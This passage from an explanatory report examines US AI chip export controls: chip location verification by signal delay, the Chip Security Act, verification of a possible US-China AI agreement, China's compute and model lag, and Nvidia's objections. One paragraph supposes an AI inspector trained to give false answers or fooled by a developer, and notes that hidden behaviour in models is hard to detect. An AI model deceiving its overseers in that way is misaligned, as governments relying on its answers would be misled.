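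BIS relies on end-use checks to trace exported goods, sending officials to visit buyers and look for the items. It carries out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts, and has only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. If a tenth of the checks concerned AI chips, there would be at most 150 such visits a year worldwide.

An inspection also shows only what is in the building that day. Someone can move the servers the following week, which is one reason for the interest in chips that can report their own location. Officials can discover that chips are missing from a data centre in Malaysia, but they need Beijing's cooperation to look for them in China. Federal agents inspected Megaspeed and its supplier audited it within one year, but a year later there was still no public account of where all its chips were.

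BIS can get more from its few visits by choosing them carefully. Comparing a large order with the buyer's electricity supply takes almost no effort, and in the OBON case it would have raised suspicion before the servers left the factory. The November rule moves some of this work to exporters and data centres, but it also gives BIS many more licence applications to review.

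## Can chips be tracked after sale, and could tracking support an agreement?

BIS can visit only a few of the data centres that hold American chips, and an owner can move the servers the day after a visit. Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want chips to prove regularly which country they are in. Most proposals would do this by timing how long a chip takes to respond to a message. Satellite navigation would work poorly because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

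### Measuring distance by delay

A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it, then sends back the signature. The signature shows which chip replied, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the signature in advance.

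Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong could not reply to a Singapore server by fibre in under about 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster, at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a smuggler with a private radio link could in theory cut the delay to about 17 milliseconds, but not to 10.

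A slow reply reveals much less about where a chip is. Congestion, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay, and each extra millisecond makes the chip look up to 100 kilometres farther away. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur took 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, that would rule out Beijing but not Hong Kong. A smuggler can also add delay, but this only makes the chip look more suspicious.

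*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical outline that draws on interviews with network researchers, suggests several ways to improve the location estimate. Each server would send about 20 messages and use the fastest reply, and several servers would combine their results. The servers would also time messages to one another over known distances to learn how fast the local network usually is. This last step narrows the search area but makes the result less certain, because about one observation in 20 falls outside the expected range. The outline therefore recommends investigating only when suspicious readings persist for hours or days.

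In tests, researchers located computers to within about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmark servers in Europe and 450 in the United States. The Center for AI Safety puts the accuracy at about 80 kilometres (50 miles). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 32 kilometres (20 miles) at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Any of these accuracies would be enough to tell a chip in Malaysia from one in China. Chips in Taiwan, or in data centres near China's land borders, are harder to distinguish because they are so close to mainland China.

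### What the test depends on

The test locates the signing key rather than the chip itself. If someone copied the key out of a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer in the chip's place. Most AI chips cannot run the test on their own, so the server's ordinary processor has to pass messages to and from them. That processor must never be able to sign for the AI chip.

Giving every chip its own key limits the damage if one key is stolen. If an expert laboratory needed a week to extract one key, ten such laboratories would need about 19 years to extract the keys from 10,000 chips. But a flaw in the software that all the chips share could expose every key at once, and a state's intelligence service would have good reason to look for one.

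Even with secure keys, the test does not show who is using a chip or for what, so it would not have revealed a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia. It also cannot find a chip that is switched off. If 1% of a million lawfully held chips were offline or behind a firewall at any time, investigators would have 10,000 unresponsive chips to explain. That is far more than BIS could check in person, so data centre operators would have to account for most of them. The test is therefore better at clearing chips that respond than at catching those that don't, but it would still give inspectors a much shorter list to concentrate on.

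Location verification seems inexpensive. IAPS estimates, cited by Transformer, that the software update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed, each costing about $25,000 a year. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, or 1% to 5% of BIS's 2026 budget. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s using rented cloud servers. James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the update would not take Nvidia much work.

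### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia was slow to endorse tracking. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

By then Nvidia had its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025 it presented the tool as optional software for monitoring temperature, power use and faults, and said that it could only read data from the chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, who worries about delays but would adopt the tool if it helped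 customers get approved for chips.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays. The tool's strongest feature is a daily check in which the chip signs a report on its own condition. According to Nvidia, this check works only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the older H100 and H200 models in the Hao Global smuggling case.

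Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts or what happens to customers who refuse. The announcement shows that Nvidia considers location checks practical, but the company sets this requirement for its own customers and decides how strict it is.

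### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 by Senator Tom Cotton, Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, and others, would require some form of chip tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives had privately told Foster that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

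The bill has become more flexible over time. The first version gave the government 180 days to act. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, allows a year, and up to about four years for stronger measures. The Commerce Department could choose among regular inspections, signed statements from American companies that keep control of their chips, and delay-based location checks. It could vary the requirements by region and company. It could also keep a record of where every exported chip is and who is using it, which no government has today.

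In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, who claims no expertise in law, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. The objection is a good one, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips to fill the empty racks.

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that leaders of both chambers had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. The defence bill would also include the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security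 Act will probably become law, though it had not by 4 December.

### The fear of back doors

In July 2025, soon after the American government said it would again allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door, a hidden way into a computer system. The suspicion had some basis, because American politicians had been calling for trackers in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches, which would let someone shut the chips down remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and argued that hackers would eventually find a way to use one.

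That objection is strong against remote shut-off but weaker against location checks, which measure a delay and give nobody control of the chip. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, overstates what the bill does when it says the bill forbids kill switches. Huizenga's text does not direct the commerce secretary to require them, but it leaves the secretary's other powers under export law unchanged, so a suspicious buyer could reasonably want a clearer promise.

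The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that data centres normally block outside messages of the kind used in location checks, so owners would have to open their firewalls to the landmark servers. A narrow opening for signed messages is a manageable risk for a commercial cloud company, but a foreign defence ministry might not accept it.

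### Stronger controls

Some proposals would restrict what a diverted chip can do. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described two of them in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Under periodic licensing, a chip stops or slows down unless it regularly receives a new signed permit. If permits lasted 30 days, a smuggler with 11,600 chips would get less than a third of the 100 days needed for the 10²⁶-operation training run in the earlier example. The other proposal would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, to keep anyone from combining smuggled chips into a large cluster.

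| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by delay | Demonstrated on H100s | Depends on secure keys and does not show who uses the chip |
| Periodic licensing | Mostly on paper | Gives someone a remote shut-off, which others could steal or abuse |
| Limits on networking | Slower links are easy to make, but fixed groups need new hardware | Distributed training needs less communication, and running a model takes few chips |
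| Tamper-evident hardware | Common in payment terminals and nuclear safeguards, but unproven on AI servers against a state | Someone has to examine the seals, and repairs break them |
| Inspection | Available now | Expensive, and accurate only for the day of the visit |

The mechanisms work better together. A seal on a server protects the signing key, and inspectors can use location checks to decide where to go and can examine the seals. Of the five, periodic licensing would be the most effective against smugglers but the hardest to get honest customers to accept. The outline of delay-based verification recommends automatic penalties, such as slowing a chip that fails its location check, only after thorough testing. Without that testing, a fault in a few landmark servers could disable a hospital's computers.

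### What two rivals would have to check

Location checks let a government find out whether its exports have reached a country it wants to exclude. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would be harder to verify, because China holds many of its chips lawfully and makes some itself. The United States would need to know what those chips were being used for. China would need the same information about chips in the United States, but the Chip Security Act exempts those chips.

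The two governments would also have little reason to rely on promises. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Separate devices could ease the fear of back doors, because both governments could help design them and take samples apart. But some of the technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a determined state.

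Each country would start by declaring its large data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the chips. If 1% of 100,000 declared chips were missing or fake, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. About the same sample size would be enough for a million chips.

Sampling cannot find chips that a country never declared. To find those, inspectors would have to compare the declarations with factory records. American companies and TSMC could supply much of the data on Nvidia's chips, but China would have to open the factories that make Huawei's. Chips sold before the agreement would be the hardest to trace, and smuggled ones might be the hardest of these, because neither government has a full record of them and China would have to admit to having them.

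Inspectors would next need to find out what the declared chips have been used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training, while the developer kept a log of the data and settings. Inspectors would later pick parts of the log at random, repeat the training and check that the resulting weights matched the recorded fingerprints. If a developer had falsified 50 of the 1,000 parts of a log, repeating 60 randomly chosen parts would catch the fraud about 95% of the time and use 6% of the original computing.

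Honest repetitions of the same computation can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers in different ways, so inspectors would need to allow some error without leaving room to cheat. They would also have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, leaving 10% of that time unexplained over 100 days would allow about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the training run in the example. Newer training methods make this harder. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers that a program then scores, which can look a lot like serving customers.

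Inspectors would need to see a developer's code and data without leaking its secrets. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using AI inspectors. For example, an AI system could read everything inside a sealed building and give only yes-or-no answers to agreed questions. A thousand such answers contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while a model stored in one terabyte contains about 8 trillion. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not trained the inspector to give false answers, and that the developer could not fool it. Current methods for detecting hidden behaviour in AI models are too weak to give that assurance, so for some years AI inspectors would probably have to assist human inspectors rather than replace them.

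### Hidden data centres

Large data centres are difficult to conceal. Satellites can photograph construction, cooling equipment and new power lines, and infrared sensors can detect heat. Epoch AI already uses commercial satellite images and building permits to estimate how much power the largest sites can use. A data centre for 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier. That much power use would be hard to explain on an empty plot of land, but it could be easier to hide beside another heavy electricity user, such as an aluminium smelter.

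The 11,600 chips in the training example would need only about 16 megawatts, as much as many factories use. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to 430 after three years, the site would draw about 0.6 megawatts, no more than a large office building. Satellites and power records can therefore support a limit on the biggest projects, but they become much less useful as the forbidden project gets smaller. To find a small project, a government would depend on spies, informants and records of where the chips went.

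Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq, where they missed most of the secret programme because they concentrated on declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places in countries that accept it. Inspectors can wipe surfaces to look for microscopic uranium particles, which are hard to remove completely. A training run leaves no such residue, so if the developer erases its records and moves the model elsewhere, an inspector who arrives a month later may find only ordinary servers.

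Inspectors would also have less time to detect violations of an AI agreement. If a state diverts plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for weapons use, the IAEA aims to detect it within about a month, because turning the material into a bomb takes roughly that long. A finished model can be copied in hours. Inspectors would therefore have to detect violations during training, and devices that monitor continuously would matter more than visits.

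### How far diplomacy has come

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no means of verification. In May 2026 Trump and Xi ordered a channel for further AI talks, which is still far short of opening data centres to inspectors. Relations over chips remained tense. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's reaction in July to the three bills, including the Chip Security Act.

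On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

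Their suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word fragment, the model gives the actual next fragment a probability *p*. Perplexity is

exp(−average of ln *p*)

and a lower number means better prediction. If a model gives three successive fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely fragments. This avoids arguments about what counts as AGI, and laboratories can calculate it cheaply on any text that the models have not seen before.

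Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.

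Kaplan's criticism is persuasive, and it matters even more between rival states. A laboratory could meet the limit by submitting a model it had deliberately made worse at prediction, or by keeping its best model out of the test. METR could examine Anthropic's internal models only because Anthropic gave it access. To enforce a capability limit on China, the United States would need similar access to Chinese laboratories, and it would have to give Chinese inspectors the same access to American ones.

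## Have the controls held back China's AI?

Without an agreement to limit AI, the United States still relies mainly on export controls to slow China down. Whether the controls have worked depends on whether one looks at China's compute, its models or its chipmaking, because the evidence suggests a very different gap in each. A country can train a very good model with a small fraction of the chips its rival owns, and it can own many good chips without being able to make them.

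### China's compute

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

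Cottier and Bye, who work for Epoch AI, identified the cooling units in satellite photographs and calculated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. Their estimate has a wide range because no one can see inside the buildings, but even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

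China seems to have enough electricity to run inefficient chips, but it doesn't have enough chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the servers' power at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 kilowatts for Nvidia's B200 on the figures used earlier.

Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, but the United States has received only about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, by Epoch's earlier estimate. China's compute is more scattered, though. If ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China is right, Horinger holds about 3% of the national total, and Colossus 2 alone has about 40% as much compute as all of China.

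### The lag in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the compute figures. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which an American model has led at every point since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a gap that ranged from 4 to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, released that April.

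The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that were not public.

CAISI's method resembles the way examiners compare students. It assumes that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

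1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*))

and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then rescales the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

The next leading Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did a little better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, roughly matched one that OpenAI had released six months earlier. In July, British and American government testers examined the hacking ability of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

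Some widely quoted percentages for the gap between Chinese and US models are very small, partly because they depend heavily on how hard the tests are. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gave about 3% in October. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. An average that includes many easy tests will show a small gap even if the gap on hard work is large.

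The newest figures on China's lag also differ. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, from 4 December, reports that Moonshot's latest model took 93 days to match an American one but was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index. A week earlier, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

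The lag has therefore moved up and down since 2023 without a clear trend, and Epoch's series doesn't go back to 2022. But the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If models now improve twice as fast, as METR concluded Anthropic's do, a six-month lag today is as large a difference in ability as a one-year lag was before. These tests also cover only models that companies have released or shared with the testers.

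### Chipmaking

The gap is widest in chip production. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The table uses estimates from the full Epoch AI study that they summarise.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
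| Average H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest chips | 113 million (made by SMIC) | 224 million (made by TSMC) |

Huawei's chip output is still growing fast, from about 800,000 in 2025. But SMIC, which now makes most of Huawei's processors, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines. It has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error.

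Defects matter most for large chips. If they fall at random on a wafer, with an average of *D* per square millimetre, the yield, or the probability that a piece of silicon with area *A* has no defects, is exp(−*AD*). In Epoch's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, the same defect rate would give a yield of 12% at 800 square millimetres. By the same formula, the 665-square-millimetre pieces in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, would have a yield of 18%, and the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the new Ascend 950 would have a yield of 35%. The 70% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why Huawei probably chose smaller pieces even though they limit what each chip can do.

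Memory currently limits production even more. Epoch expects only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year to use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 to use a slower kind. The rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or got from smugglers, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Many of the 2025 chips also contained TSMC silicon, which Huawei had bought through another company. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

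China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so more memory would help Huawei much less than it first appears.

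### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Huawei's chips are already good enough to serve customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on them. DeepSeek says they handle large-scale live traffic. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT as a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first word fragment, then about 138 fragments a second. Conditions were favourable, because 97% of the input repeated text that the system had already processed, and the chips had to work through only the remaining 3%.

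Training is harder to do on Chinese chips. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software was a large part of the problem. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei has since said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training. According to Tom's Hardware, a team led by Huawei also used at least 1,000 of its chips for the later stages of training a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights. Neither amounts to training a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim, among others.

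Experts disagree about how soon this will change. Epoch thinks Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (2026) say in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei's software and tools are already mature, and they expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on them by 2027 or 2028.

### The China that no one can observe

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing today's China with a China that had been free to buy any chip since 2022. Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't isolate their effect, because they began at almost the same time as the AI boom. The first rule came in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. The US government has also changed the rules several times since then, and Chinese companies stockpiled before some of the changes.

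France offers a partial comparison. French companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, but Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch's index, while a model that China's Alibaba had released a month earlier scored 139. Access to chips is not enough to produce a leading model. But China has much larger technology companies than France and might have done far more with the same access.

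The effect on compute is easier to estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Measured by raw speed, those chips would also provide slightly more compute than ChinaTalk estimates China has now in total.

However, China might not buy everything on offer, so some of the shortage may be Beijing's choice. By November, China had received only a small fraction of the H200s that the January rule could have allowed, and Shan and Patel mention pressure within the country to build a fully domestic industry.

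### Shortage, substitution or leakage

One reading is that the controls have held back China's AI. DeepSeek said in April that it could serve V4 to only a limited number of users until Huawei delivered more chips, according to the South China Morning Post. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home.

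But American companies are short of compute too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited use because of high demand. Chinese complaints about shortages are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the controls have held China back. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese buyers consistently paid much more than others for the same chip, or if internal records showed that Chinese laboratories had shrunk training runs because they could not get enough chips.

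Others argue that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient and sent customers to Huawei. The controls accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency, according to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), an article on a Hangzhou government website. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes developers adapting their models to use less compute and to run on Chinese hardware.

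DeepSeek's prices seem to support this. V4 Pro costs $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge $30 and $25 for their leading models. But those models are better. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with a small OpenAI model of similar ability, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test. Huawei also released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, four years before the controls, so it would have competed with Nvidia anyway. The case for substitution would be much stronger if a Chinese company trained a frontier model entirely on chips with Chinese processors and memory.

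The third possibility is that the controls leaked too much for anyone to judge them. Epoch and Nanos and colleagues estimate that smuggled chips make up a third or more of China's compute. Rented chips add to this, and many of Huawei's own chips contained foreign parts that the controls should have stopped. If so, the last four years show the effect of badly enforced controls, and strictly enforced ones might do much more.

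The next two years should provide a better test, because Huawei's stock of foreign memory chips is running out just as Washington restricts chip rentals abroad. If Chinese models then fall further behind, the leaks were probably helping them keep up. If they don't, the likely explanations are better algorithms, more Chinese chips or distillation from American models. The controls can leak and still limit China's supply, since a company that pays smugglers for chips cannot get all the chips it wants legally.

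### What a model's score leaves out

A benchmark usually measures one copy of a model, and China has enough compute to train a competitive one. A cluster of Horinger's size, running at 40% of its top speed, could perform the 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example in about 36 days. Colossus 2 would need less than three, so its owner could spend the other 33 days running the finished model or testing ideas for the next one.

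More chips can also run more copies of a model. Suppose each AI agent needs one H100-equivalent, and China and the United States both use half their compute for agents. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents would then support 1.4 million agents, and an American stock seven times as large would support about 10 million. Even if both countries had equally good models, American companies could write more software or search more programs for security flaws at the same time. Lennart Heim of RAND, quoted in Hanso (2025), argues that an advantage in compute grows into a wider economic advantage.

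AI research done by agents may depend on compute even more, because both the agents and their experiments run on chips. If the speed of research rose with the square root of compute, a country with seven times as many chips would do research about 2.6 times as fast. The square root is only an illustration, and a follower that can copy the leader's methods would fall behind much more slowly. But if AI systems take over most research, the number of chips could determine how quickly the next model arrives, and a small lag today would be a poor guide to the future gap.

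Huawei's disadvantage is smaller for running models, because memory speed matters more there. The Ascend 950DT moves 4 terabytes of data a second and Nvidia's B300 moves 8, but Epoch assumes that Huawei's chip costs about half as much. For this kind of work, China's main difficulty is getting enough chips.

### How much time the controls have bought

China's best public models lagged behind American ones by six to eight months in CAISI's tests this year. The controls cannot have delayed them by more than that, unless China would have overtaken the United States without the controls. Some of the lag probably has other causes, such as the American companies' head start.

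A rough calculation gives a similar range. Suppose China's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for the world, and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If the controls have cut China's compute by a factor of *F*, they have delayed its stock of compute by ln *F* / ln 2.6 years. The delay in what its models can do is shorter, ln *F* / ln 7.8 years, because better algorithms make up part of the loss.

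| Share of its compute that China has kept | Delay in compute | Delay in model ability |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 9 months | 4 months |
| A third | 14 months | 6 months |
| A fifth | 20 months | 9 months |

A plausible guess is that the controls have left China with half the compute it would otherwise have, since 3 million H200s would roughly double its compute. If they had left it with only a fifth, then either China should have been ahead without the controls, or its developers made up for part of the loss in other ways. The evidence therefore supports a delay of a few months in China's best models, though it cannot rule out almost no delay. The controls may also have set back how widely China can use those models by about a year.

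The delay in chipmaking is probably longer. Epoch expects Huawei's first chip with roughly the peak performance of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200. It also doubts that China will make its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. China was already behind in 2022, so the controls account for only part of the delay. They have also given Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and Nvidia says the United States will eventually lose its lead as a result.

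## What do companies and governments object, and are they right?

Nvidia has campaigned against the controls more than any other company, and it would probably gain the most from their removal. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that America is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He accepted that the United States should get the best chips first, and more of them than any other country. But he wants permission to sell older ones. When he said this at the hearing, Senator Katie Britt called the idea "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

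Huang was a weak witness for this argument. Until recently he denied that anyone was diverting chips. He also used to be certain that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). Two days before the Senate hearing, he spent nearly 12 hours before House members, largely saying that he did not know or could not recall. Curi (2026), in *Willful blindness*, reports that a Republican chairman afterwards used the phrase "willful blindness" about him. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang's record is a good reason to distrust his assurances about where chips go, but it doesn't show whether selling older chips is a mistake.

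### Lost revenue

Designing a leading chip costs billions of dollars before anyone buys one, so a company with more customers can afford more research. Customers in China and Hong Kong supplied $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. After the US government demanded a licence for the H20 that April, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It says it also lost about $10.5 billion in sales over two quarters. Huang has put the Chinese market at around $50 billion a year.

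These sums would cripple most companies, but Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, or $10.5 billion about every eight days. It made a profit of $65.3 billion that quarter and spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). For the next quarter, it expects revenue of about $130 billion, assuming that no data-centre chips go to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The same forecast puts operating expenses, which include all its research, at about $11 billion. Nvidia's payout to shareholders in the October quarter was about two and a half times that amount, so it is not cutting research for lack of Chinese customers.

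Figures for lost sales also overstate the damage while chips are scarce. As long as the memory shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell nearly every chip it makes, so those it cannot sell in China go to buyers elsewhere. If demand elsewhere collapsed, losing its Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia much more.

The objection is stronger for companies that make chipmaking machines, because some of them have been selling roughly a third of their output to Chinese factories. Applied Materials, the largest American company in this group, told investors in October 2025 that one rule, which extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, would cost it about $600 million over the following year. That is still only about 2% of its sales.

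### A protected market for Huawei

Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, when he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He argues that every Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead. Its purchases help fund Huawei's next chip, and its engineers find and fix faults in Huawei's software. In time, Huawei's products would be good enough to compete with Nvidia's abroad.

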